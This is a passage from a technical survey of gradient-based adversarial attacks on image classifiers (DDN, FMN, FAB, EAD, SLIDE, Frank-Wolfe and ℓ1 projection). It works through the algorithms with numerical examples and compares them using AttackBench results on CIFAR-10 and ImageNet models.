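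Suppose, as in the earlier example for choosing c, that the label changes once the perturbation reaches a length of 1.5. Starting from ε = 1, DDN fails nine times and then succeeds at 1.551. The radius then falls to 1.474, where the attack fails, and rises to 1.547, where it succeeds. Since 0.95 × 1.05 is slightly less than 1, each successful perturbation is slightly shorter than the last. After 24 more steps, the attack succeeds at 1.502 and has computed a total of about 35 gradients. A real search takes longer because it must also find the direction.

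*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports perturbations comparable to those of the best ℓ2 attacks of the time, with far fewer iterations. The same methods won the untargeted category of the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Attackers in that contest had no access to the models' gradients, so it tested how well the examples transferred more than how small the perturbations were.

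The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Roli and colleagues published in 2021, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It takes a normalised gradient step and projects the perturbation onto a ball of radius ε in the chosen norm. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary:

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m/‖g‖_q,

where m is the correct class's lead, g is the gradient of m and q is the dual exponent. After a success, it shrinks ε to no more than the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation so far. After a failure, it lets ε grow by a few per cent. Both the step size and the rate of change of ε decrease during the run, so the oscillation around the boundary dies down.

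DDN and FMN look for the smallest perturbation by solving a fixed-budget problem and adjusting the budget as they run. FMN therefore avoids the difficulty of using the ℓ∞ norm as a penalty.

### Following the decision boundary

Croce and Hein's FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, approximates the boundary between two classes by a plane. At the current point it computes the linear estimate of the distance to each wrong class's boundary, and picks the nearest. It then projects two points onto that plane, within the pixel range: the current point x′ and the original image x. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections,

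x′ ← (1 − α) · P(x′) + α · P(x),

with both steps slightly lengthened so that the result tends to cross the boundary. If the new point is adversarial, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards x. DeepFool projects only the current point, so nothing pulls it back towards the original image. FAB works in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and since it has no step size in the usual sense, the scale of the gradient doesn't matter.

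FAB's disadvantage is that it needs a gradient for every wrong class. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, one implementation made 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image, which is consistent with about 180 iterations of nine backward passes each. This would be impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack runs a version that targets only nine of them.

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and finds the decision boundary by binary search. It then moves along the boundary towards the original image. It chooses each step by solving a small optimisation problem, which finds the point closest to the original image in the chosen norm that lies on the linearised boundary, within the pixel range and within a set radius of the current point. The radius keeps each step in the region where the linear approximation is still good. The attack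 works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

A search near the boundary gets useful gradients from the start, but the attacker must first find a misclassified image to start from.

### Adjusting the weight during the search

Augmented Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but update its weight as the search proceeds. ALMA, an attack by Rony, Granger and colleagues (2021), does this for each image separately, and is available for ℓ1 and ℓ2. In its simplest form, the update of the weight μ is

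μ ← max(0, μ + ρ · h(x + δ)),

where h is positive while the correct class still leads and negative after the label changes, and ρ sets the speed. The weight rises as long as the attack fails and falls once it has gone further than necessary. ALMA smooths these changes and adds a penalty term that makes the search more stable.

In the earlier example, the margin was 6 − 4r at distance r, and the attack minimised r² plus the weighted margin. For a given weight μ, the best distance is r = 2μ, so h = 6 − 8μ. Starting from μ = 0.5 with ρ = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, and approaches 0.75, the value of c at which the Carlini-Wagner attack just succeeded. ALMA takes only one gradient step between updates, so it finds the weight and the perturbation together.

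Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), by Matyasko and Chau (2021), also updates the weight during the run. It lowers the norm directly with a proximal step instead of following the norm's gradient. In ℓ∞, this step lowers all the largest changes to a common level, which prevents the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner found. If two coordinates have changed by 0.50 and 0.49 and the step may remove 0.05 in total, both end at 0.47. A related attack, PDGD, uses ordinary gradients and works in ℓ2.

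### Adding an ℓ1 term

The elastic-net attack (EAD), which Chen, Sharma and colleagues published in 2018, adds an ℓ1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁.

The squared ℓ2 term hardly affects small changes, because its gradient, 2δ, shrinks along with them. The ℓ1 term pushes every changed coordinate towards zero with the same strength, which favours sparse perturbations. But its gradient switches between +1 and −1 as a coordinate passes through zero, so an ordinary descent step overshoots and rarely leaves a coordinate exactly unchanged.

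EAD uses iterative shrinkage-thresholding instead. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, c · f plus the squared length, and then soft-thresholds the perturbation. The ℓ1 projection also soft-thresholds, but EAD always uses the fixed amount β. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.30, −0.02 and 0.004 become 0.29, −0.01 and 0. EAD clips the result to the pixel range, so it doesn't need the tanh variables.

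EAD still searches for c, which takes 9,000 gradients per image if it tries nine values with 1,000 iterations each. The user also has to choose β. Tramèr and Boneh consider such attacks too computationally intensive for adversarial training. Stopping each descent early avoids much of this computation. On ImageNet, the version in the Foolbox library averaged 403 forward and 206 backward passes, less than a third as many as PDPGD, and its perturbations were nearly as small.

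### Changing as few coordinates as possible

Under ℓ0, a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1, so almost any small adjustment leaves the norm unchanged and its gradient is zero. The attacker therefore needs either a substitute with a useful gradient or a rule for choosing which coordinates to change.

The σ-zero attack replaces the count with the smooth sum

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a coordinate changed by 0.3 contributes 0.99, and one changed by 0.01 contributes only 0.09. The attack lowers this sum and the correct class's lead together, with normalised gradient steps. After each step, it also sets to zero every change below a threshold, which rises when the attack succeeds and falls when it fails. The threshold thus plays a part like that of the radius in DDN.

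Other ℓ0 attacks choose coordinates more directly. The ℓ0 version of PGD fixes the number of changes in advance and keeps only that many of the largest changes after each step. VFGA adds changes gradually and stops as soon as the attack succeeds.

### AttackBench: a comparison at equal cost

Papers that introduce attacks usually test them on different models and with different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare 20 attacks under the same conditions. They used each library's default settings and tested five models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and four models on 5,000 ImageNet images.

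Each attack may make a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image, which allows 1,000 steps for most attacks. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts the passes. When the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which stops the attack's progress without changing its code. The wrapper also records the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack finds, because many implementations return only their last one.

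A fixed-budget attack must split its passes across ten runs at different perturbation budgets, so PGD gets only about 100 steps per run. Minimum-norm attacks such as DDN can use all 1,000 passes in one search. Time per pass also varies between attacks. On one CIFAR-10 model, DDN took 278 seconds and the original ℓ2 code for APGD took 709, though APGD made fewer passes.

The formula for the optimality score is

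score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best results from all the attacks combined reduce accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined best results. Each area equals the average size of the smallest perturbations found, counting zero for images the model misclassifies without an attack and ε₀ for images where the attack fails. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 2, A* = 0.6 and A = 0.72, the attack's average is 20% larger than the combined best, but its score is 90%.

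The table gives the two highest-scoring attacks on CIFAR-10 and the highest on ImageNet.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, highest | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, over 98% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% |

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, single out the same four attacks, σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, as consistently the strongest.

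Nearly all the highest-scoring attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size. None of them uses a fixed step size, and few use Adam, the optimiser in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Averages hide large differences between models, so the next table gives ℓ2 scores for each of the five CIFAR-10 models, using one implementation of each attack. The certified model has provable guarantees. The calibrated model was trained to give adversarial examples low confidence. The obfuscated model has an activation function that makes its gradients unreliable, and the augmented model was trained on adversarial examples made from extra generated images.

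| ℓ2 attack | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Obfuscated | Augmented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
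| Brendel-Bethge | 26.5 | 40.9 | 78.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 30.9 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack came within four points of DDN on the undefended and augmented models. Its lower average comes mostly from the certified and calibrated models. Later attacks are therefore not always much better at 1,000 steps, but their results vary less across models.

ALMA had the highest score of these attacks on the undefended and augmented models. FAB did nearly as well as DDN on every model except the obfuscated one, where FAB scored 1.2% and DeepFool about 1%. FAB and DeepFool both jump to where a linear approximation places the boundary, so unreliable gradients send them far from the right place. DDN and APGD take limited steps and can recover from a bad gradient.

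The Brendel-Bethge scores are weak evidence about the method. On the undefended model, the attack made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and it succeeded on 5.4% of images, about the share the model misclassified anyway. It evidently failed to find a starting point and never reached the boundary. On the calibrated model, it averaged 178 backward passes, succeeded on 81.6% of images and scored 78.5%.

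Small choices in the code can matter as much as the algorithm. On the calibrated model, DDN scored 98.0% in a version marked "NQ", probably for "no quantisation", and 82.4% in the standard version from the same library. The standard version rounds the image to 256 levels during the search, which may be too coarse for perturbations this small.

### Do these figures show that ℓ∞ is easier?

They do for simple attacks. The next table compares Foolbox's PGD across norms on three of the same models, with about 1,000 steps in each case. It also gives the highest score of any attack.

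| Model | ℓ∞: PGD / highest | ℓ2: PGD / highest | ℓ1: PGD / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 93.4 / 97.8 | 60.6 / 88.7 | 60 / 91 |
| Calibrated | 96.5 / 99.0 | 87.3 / 98.0 | 58 / 94 |
| Obfuscated | 76.0 / 95.8 | 70.6 / 95.8 | 61 / 93 |

PGD trailed the best attack by 2.5 to 20 points in ℓ∞, 11 to 28 in ℓ2 and 31 to 36 in ℓ1, and the gap was smallest in ℓ∞ on all three models. The ℓ1 figures depend on the step Foolbox uses, since PGD has no standard form in that norm.

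Default settings also mattered less in ℓ∞. On the certified model, PGD from five libraries scored between 93.4% and 95.0% in ℓ∞, but between 19.5% and 68.9% in ℓ2. Without the lowest result, the ℓ2 range is still eight points. This fits the argument that sign steps need less tuning, though the libraries may differ in more than their step sizes.

That advantage doesn't extend to every setting. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% in ℓ∞ and 36.2% in ℓ2, while another library's version scored 97.0% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original used cross-entropy loss and the other version used DLR loss. A poor choice of loss therefore lowered the score about as much in ℓ∞ as in ℓ2.

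The case is weaker for the best attacks. The highest scores on ImageNet are within about a point of each other in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. The highest score on either dataset is in ℓ0, where a useful gradient is hardest to get. But the comparison included only six ℓ0 implementations, and σ-zero was so far ahead on CIFAR-10 that it was scored largely against its own results.

The formula also makes scores hard to compare between norms. If one very robust image doubles ε₀ from 2 to 4 in the earlier example, the score rises from 90% to 96%, even though the attack's perturbations on the other images haven't changed. The score therefore depends on how much the distances vary between images, and that variation may differ between norms. This could explain a difference of a few points between the best attacks, but it is less likely to explain the whole difference between PGD's ℓ∞ and ℓ1 scores.

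### Combining attacks

Cinà and colleagues noted that no attack reached 100%, so combining several should help. Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of passes among minimum-norm attacks. Their pool includes DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD, PDGD, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as FMN does. At each stage, their procedure gives more passes to the attack that raises the average optimality score most per extra pass. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

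The combinations are not just lists of the best single attacks. The ℓ2 combination uses ALMA, PDGD and the new APGD, but not DDN, the joint leader in AttackBench. ALMA's failures on some models matter less when other attacks cover those models. In the ℓ1 combination, FMN's main run gets only 50 steps (100 passes), because further steps rarely improved the combined result.

The table gives average optimality on the 13 test models. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and interpolated between them.

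| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |

Tripling the number of passes raised the score by 0.3 points in ℓ∞, 0.7 in ℓ2 and 1.1 in ℓ1. At the usual budgets, the largest combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in ℓ2 and 0.6 points more in ℓ1, but 0.2 points less in ℓ∞. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

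AutoAttack is weak in ℓ2 mainly on models trained for other norms. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 alone, its robust accuracies were within 0.1 points of those of the largest combination.

Scionis and colleagues think the small gain in ℓ∞ likely reflects how often researchers use that norm for training and evaluation, since 22 of their 30 models trained on ℓ∞ perturbations alone. But AutoAttack's average optimality is also higher in ℓ∞ on the four ℓ2-trained models, at 99.7% compared with 99.3% in ℓ2, which suggests that training isn't the whole explanation. That gap is less than half a point, however, and the comparison can't rule out that ℓ∞ attacks are better developed.

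## SLIDE: making the ℓ1 step less sparse

PGD is slow in ℓ1 because its steepest-ascent step changes only one coordinate. EAD is also slow because it needs thousands of iterations. Tramèr and Boneh wanted an ℓ1 attack fast enough to run on every training image and strong enough to be worth training against. They kept PGD but replaced its step with one that changes many coordinates at once, and called the attack Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE).

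### The algorithm

The user chooses the budget ε, the number of steps, the step size γ and a percentile q. The attack starts from δ = 0 and repeats four operations:

- Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
- Set eᵢ = sign(gᵢ) if |gᵢ| is at or above the q-th percentile of all the absolute gradients, and eᵢ = 0 otherwise.
- Add γ · e/‖e‖₁ to δ.
- Project δ onto the ℓ1 ball of radius ε by soft-thresholding.

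If k coordinates pass the threshold, ‖e‖₁ is k, so each of them moves by γ/k and the step has ℓ1 size γ. Each step moves about 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image at q = 99% and about 154 at q = 95%.

SLIDE also ignores any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the pixel range, so it doesn't spend part of the step on changes that can't happen. (Its projection handles the pixel range less well, a flaw that a later attack corrected.)

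The percentile q determines how many coordinates SLIDE moves in each step. At q = 0, it moves every coordinate by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in an ℓ∞ attack. When q is so high that only the largest gradient passes, it takes the ℓ1 steepest-ascent step. In between, it selects the coordinates with the largest gradients in absolute value and moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign.

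### What a denser step gains and loses

For a linear loss, the gain from a step is γ times the average |gᵢ| of the selected coordinates. Adding a coordinate with a smaller gradient lowers that average, so a denser step gains less. With the gradient (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1) and γ = 0.4, keeping two coordinates gives the step (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) and a gain of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28, compared with 0.36 for the steepest-ascent step.

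The denser step also has a smaller squared Euclidean length, γ²/k. This lowers the earlier bound on the error of the linear approximation, which is half the largest curvature times the squared length. The next table subtracts this worst-case error, using an invented curvature of 3.

| Coordinates moved | Step | Linear gain | Gain after worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.12 |
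| 2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.133, −0.133, 0.133, 0) | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Here, a step that changes two coordinates gives the best guaranteed gain. A one-coordinate step would be best if the loss had no curvature, and more curvature would favour steps that change even more coordinates.

A denser step also loses less gain when the gradient is outdated. In the earlier example of this error, the steepest-ascent step changed the wrong coordinate and lost 44% of its gain. The two-coordinate step would lose nothing, because the outdated and true gradients are largest in the same two coordinates.

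SLIDE can stall once the perturbation has used up the budget. Suppose the attack has changed k coordinates and the next step selects the same k, with the same signs. The step adds γ/k to the size of each change and soft-thresholding then subtracts γ/k, so the perturbation stays the same. In the example, with a budget of 0.4 and a linear loss, SLIDE reaches (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) after one step and stays there, although the best perturbation is (0.4, 0, 0, 0). Each step changes the selected coordinates by equal amounts, so the attack can't shift budget from the second to the first.

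On a real network, the gradient changes as the image moves, and coordinates drop out of the selection when they reach the edge of the pixel range. The selection therefore keeps changing, and the attack need not freeze. But Croce and Hein observed that the loss under SLIDE soon levelled off on two CIFAR-10 models, which is consistent with freezing, though it doesn't prove it.

So dense steps suit the start of an attack, when it isn't yet clear which coordinates matter, and sparse steps suit the end, when the budget should be concentrated on those that do. A fixed q is a compromise between the two. Croce and Hein tried different values on CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that moving 1% of the coordinates worked best on average, but the best value differed between classifiers. Their attack therefore starts by moving a fifth of all coordinates, about 614, and reduces the number as it goes.

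The best concentration for the final perturbation is less clear than the linear example suggests. Zhong and colleagues point out that the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses. In Shirian and colleagues' experiment, capping the change to each coordinate made an ℓ1 attack more successful, which also suggests that attacks can concentrate the budget too much.

### Against steepest ascent and Frank-Wolfe

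Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with two other ℓ1 attacks on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, tracking the cross-entropy loss over up to 1,000 steps. On MNIST they tried percentiles q from 98% to 99.5%, so each SLIDE step changed from 16 down to 4 of the 784 coordinates. On CIFAR-10 they tried 85% to 99%, which corresponds to 461 down to 31 coordinates. With a suitable q, SLIDE raised the loss far more than either alternative.

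One alternative was PGD with the steepest-ascent step. It did much worse, as the one-coordinate argument predicts.

The comparison measures loss, however, and a higher loss doesn't always mean more misclassified images. With ten classes, an image is certainly misclassified once its loss exceeds ln 10, about 2.3, and the CIFAR-10 losses in this experiment are on a scale that runs to 30. Much of SLIDE's lead may therefore come from raising the loss on images that were already misclassified. The same advantage could matter more on defended models, where an attack may barely reach the decision boundary.

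The other alternative is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used to attack ImageNet models in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. At each step, the algorithm finds the allowed point that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. Since the allowed set is convex, every point on the way is also allowed, so the algorithm needs no projection.

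Kang and colleagues called their algorithm "more principled" than the optimisation in existing ℓ1 attacks such as EAD. It does treat the pixel range more carefully than SLIDE. The pseudocode in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) works directly with the part of the ℓ1 ball inside the pixel range. It ranks the coordinates by gradient size and moves as many of the top ones as the budget allows, each to its limit. If a typical coordinate can move by 0.5, a budget of 2000/255, or 7.84, is enough to move about 15 of them.

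That number is not far below the 31 coordinates that SLIDE moves at q = 99%, so excessive sparsity may not be the main reason the Frank-Wolfe attack performs poorly. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this to its step sizes, which shrink in proportion to 1/t at step t. If the step size is exactly 1/t, the first step goes all the way to its target and the hundredth goes a hundredth of the way. This schedule suits convex problems, where the method can recover from a poor start. A network's loss isn't convex, so large early steps followed by tiny ones make the attack more likely to settle near a poor local optimum.

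This explanation is plausible, but Tramèr and Boneh offer it as a belief and report no run of the Frank-Wolfe attack with a different schedule. It does suggest caution about judging an attack by whether more steps change its results. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* reports that its attacks gave nearly the same results with 50 steps as with 200. We would expect the same of an attack with shrinking steps even if it had settled on a poor solution, because the later steps barely move the image.

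In more recent tests on logistic regression, *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that standard Frank-Wolfe and a version with momentum both ran faster than PGD and lowered test accuracy further. This is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, because the gradient in two-class logistic regression has the same direction at every point, so a large first step can't take the attack in the wrong direction.

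The paper also shows ℓ1 attacks on VGG-19 with CIFAR-10 images. In one example, 15 Frank-Wolfe steps with a budget of only 64/255 changed the network's label from "deer" to "bird" by altering at most a few pixels. The perturbation is sparse partly because each step on a plain ℓ1 ball targets a single coordinate. Individual examples don't give a success rate, so they don't show how the attack would compare with SLIDE.

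### Against EAD

Comparing SLIDE with EAD is a stricter test. Tramèr and Boneh ran both attacks, along with the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, on five CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. SLIDE took 100 steps with 20 restarts. As with the Carlini-Wagner attack, they discarded any EAD perturbation that exceeded the budget. The table gives each model's accuracy under each attack, and the last column counts an image as correct only if all three attacks failed.

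| Perturbations used in training | SLIDE | EAD | Pointwise Attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 19.4% | 17.6% | 52.7% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 84.7% | 66.2% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞, both used for each image | 61.1% | 61.5% | 81.7% | 60.8% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞, stronger used for each image | 63.1% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 62.5% |

Tramèr and Boneh call SLIDE competitive with EAD, and on these models the two are never more than 1.8 points apart. The largest gap is on the ℓ∞-trained model, where 194 of the 1,000 images withstood SLIDE and 176 withstood EAD. Only 164 withstood all three attacks, so SLIDE missed at least 30 images with an adversarial example inside the budget. (On MNIST, gradient masking makes the same comparison harder to read.)

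SLIDE is therefore "competitive" with EAD in the sense that it is about as strong and needs less computation. How much less depends on the number of restarts. A full EAD search needs about 9,000 gradients per image. One SLIDE run of 100 steps needs 100, which is about 90 times fewer. The evaluation's 20 restarts raise this to 2,000, which is still between four and five times fewer than EAD.

EAD needs more computation than SLIDE, but because it is a minimum-norm attack, one search covers every ε, while SLIDE has to run again for each new one.

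Croce and Hein later ran both attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ1 budget of 12. In the shorter runs, SLIDE used 100 iterations and EAD used 900. In the longer runs, SLIDE used 1,000 iterations, split across ten restarts, and EAD used 9,000. Four of the models were trained on ℓ1 perturbations, alone or together with other norms. The other eight were defences against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy within each group.

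| Models | SLIDE, 100 | EAD, 900 | SLIDE, 1,000 | EAD, 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained on ℓ1 perturbations | 57.4% | 55.8% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| Eight others | 28.3% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

In both settings, EAD was stronger than SLIDE on all four ℓ1-trained models, and SLIDE was stronger on the other eight. One possible reason is that the ℓ1-trained models had trained on perturbations from attacks with steps much like SLIDE's, and had learned to resist that kind of perturbation slightly better than ℓ1 perturbations in general.

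The results for the eight other models are harder to reconcile with those of Tramèr and Boneh, who found EAD slightly stronger on their ℓ∞-trained model. The larger budget doesn't explain the difference. Croce and Hein repeated the high-compute comparison with a budget of 8, close to 2000/255, and on one ℓ∞-trained model EAD reduced accuracy to 28.8% while SLIDE reduced it to 23.1%. The two papers used different models and may have set EAD up differently.

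Restarts helped SLIDE most on those eight models, lowering the average by six points, compared with just over one point on the ℓ1-trained models. Each restart needs a random starting point, because the algorithm would otherwise repeat the same run from δ = 0. Newer ℓ1 attacks generally beat both EAD and SLIDE, even when SLIDE uses restarts.

### Changing the number of coordinates at random

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses a similar ℓ1 step but draws k, the number of coordinates to move, at random from 5 to 20 instead of fixing a percentile. A step of size α moves each selected coordinate by α/k. On CIFAR-10, α is 1, so each selected coordinate moves by 0.05 to 0.2. The budget is 12, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball after 12 steps. A SLIDE step of the same size at q = 99% would move 31 coordinates by about 0.03 each.

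Varying k means the attack doesn't depend on one choice of sparsity. It also makes the deadlock described above less likely, because a step that selects fewer coordinates than the perturbation contains shifts budget towards the selected ones. If SLIDE is stuck at (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) in the four-coordinate example, a one-coordinate step of size 0.4 moves the perturbation to (0.6, −0.2, 0, 0), which projects to (0.4, 0, 0, 0), the best perturbation for the linear loss. The paper's own reason for randomising k is that it reduced gradient masking in the models trained on the attack.

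One of the paper's own models allows a rough comparison with SLIDE. The model had trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations of every image. With 100 steps and ten restarts at a budget of 12, the random-k attack left it with 54.0% accuracy on 1,000 test images. Croce and Hein gave SLIDE the same number of steps and restarts and measured 52.3%. EAD, with nine times as many iterations, reduced accuracy to 50.0%. On this model, at least, the sparser random steps did not improve on SLIDE's fixed 1%, and both attacks missed adversarial examples that the slower EAD search could find.

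## Respecting the pixel range in ℓ1 attacks

SLIDE and the random-k attack project the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball, then clip the image to the pixel range. *Mind the Box* shows that this wastes part of the ℓ1 budget. The attacker is searching the intersection of the ball and the pixel range, and the paper's own attack, ℓ1-APGD, projects onto that intersection exactly.

### How clipping wastes budget

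Take an image with two coordinates, x = (0.8, 0.5), and an ℓ1 budget of 0.4. A gradient step moves it to (1.3, 0.7), a change of (0.5, 0.2) with an ℓ1 size of 0.7. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.4 subtracts 0.15 from each change and leaves (0.35, 0.05). The first coordinate can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches the maximum pixel value of 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.2, 0.05). This has an ℓ1 size of 0.25, which leaves 0.15 of the budget unused.

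The nearest allowed change is (0.2, 0.2), which uses all 0.4. The ball projection had reduced the second coordinate to make room for a change to the first that the pixel range didn't permit.

Clipping after projection always gives an allowed point, because clipping only moves coordinates back towards the original image. But the resulting perturbation is never larger in ℓ1 size than the one from exact projection, and Croce and Hein prove that under mild conditions it is strictly smaller whenever the ball projection leaves the pixel range. This makes parts of the allowed set hard to reach. In the example, projecting and then clipping reaches (0.2, 0.2) only if the two proposed changes are equal. Exact projection reaches it from any proposal in which the second change is at least 0.2 and the first is at least as large as the second.

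Clipping to the pixel range shrinks sparse steps the most. Croce and Hein simulated steps of size ε = 12 on random images, and when a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping left the perturbation well inside the ball. A step of 12 spread over 31 coordinates moves each by 0.39, which takes many of them out of range, while the same step spread over 614 coordinates moves each by only 0.02.

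The simulation probably overstates the waste in a single SLIDE step, since SLIDE's step size in the experiments was 3.06, or about 0.1 per coordinate. With the exact projection, SLIDE and the random-k attack both improved slightly. ℓ1-APGD, which takes steps of up to ε, improved much more.

### The exact projection

Let v be the proposed change and rᵢ the room that coordinate i has in the direction of vᵢ, which is 1 − xᵢ for an increase and xᵢ for a decrease. The exact projection keeps the sign of each vᵢ and gives the change a size of

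max(0, min(|vᵢ| − λ, rᵢ)).

This is again soft-thresholding followed by clipping. The older attacks compute λ, the amount subtracted, as if the pixel range didn't exist, while the exact projection computes it so that the total after clipping equals ε. If clipping alone brings the total within ε, λ is zero, as in the example above.

The total falls as λ rises, and its slope changes only where a coordinate comes off its range limit, at λ = |vᵢ| − rᵢ, or reaches zero, at λ = |vᵢ|. To find λ, the attacker sorts these 2d values, goes through them in order to find the interval that contains the answer, and solves a linear equation within that interval. The sorting takes O(d log d) time, the same order as for the plain ℓ1 ball.

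Reversing the two older operations isn't enough either. The table shows the three procedures on the proposed change (0.5, 0.2).

| Budget | Project, then clip | Clip, then project | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.2, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.2, 0.1) |

At a budget of 0.3, clipping first uses the whole budget but divides it differently. It splits the budget equally between the two coordinates, although the original step was much larger in the first.

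Researchers avoided this projection before 2021. Kang and colleagues called it "a complicated operation" and chose the Frank-Wolfe algorithm for that reason, as did *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Wang and colleagues derived the form of the solution in 2019, but they did not give an algorithm or analyse how much computation it requires. Croce and Hein acknowledge that they learned of this derivation only after their paper was accepted.

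In practice the projection adds little to an attack's running time. For 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SLIDE took about 25 seconds and ℓ1-APGD 27. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* gives the computation required for projection as a reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe in ℓ1, but these timings suggest that avoiding projection would save little time on a network of ordinary size.

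Shirian and colleagues extend the formula to attacks that also cap the change to each coordinate. They replace rᵢ with the smaller of rᵢ and the cap, and find λ by repeatedly halving an interval instead of sorting.

### The best step inside the pixel range

The pixel range also changes the steepest-ascent step, because no single coordinate can absorb a budget of 12.

For a linear loss, the best step moves the coordinate with the largest gradient to the edge of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out, which may leave the last coordinate partway. If a step instead used budget on one coordinate while another with a larger gradient still had room, shifting some of that budget to the second would increase the gain.

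With the gradient (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1), a budget of 0.4 and the image (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5), the first coordinate can rise by 0.1 before reaching 1, and the second can fall by 0.2 before reaching 0. That leaves 0.1 for the third, so the step is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0), which gains 0.22, compared with 0.09 from putting the whole budget on the first coordinate and clipping. Kang and colleagues were already computing this step in 2019, as the target of each Frank-Wolfe iteration.

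Croce and Hein calculated how many coordinates such a step changes on average. They assume the image's coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each coordinate's room is then uniform too, with an average of ½, whatever the gradient's signs. The step changes the first k coordinates in the ranking, where k is the smallest number of coordinates whose combined room reaches ε.

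The expected k is twice the expected combined room of those coordinates. That room is slightly more than ε, since the last coordinate usually has more room than is needed. A standard result on sums of uniform random numbers gives an average excess of about ⅓, so the expected k is about 2ε + ⅔. For ε = 12, this agrees with the 24.67 that Croce and Hein report.

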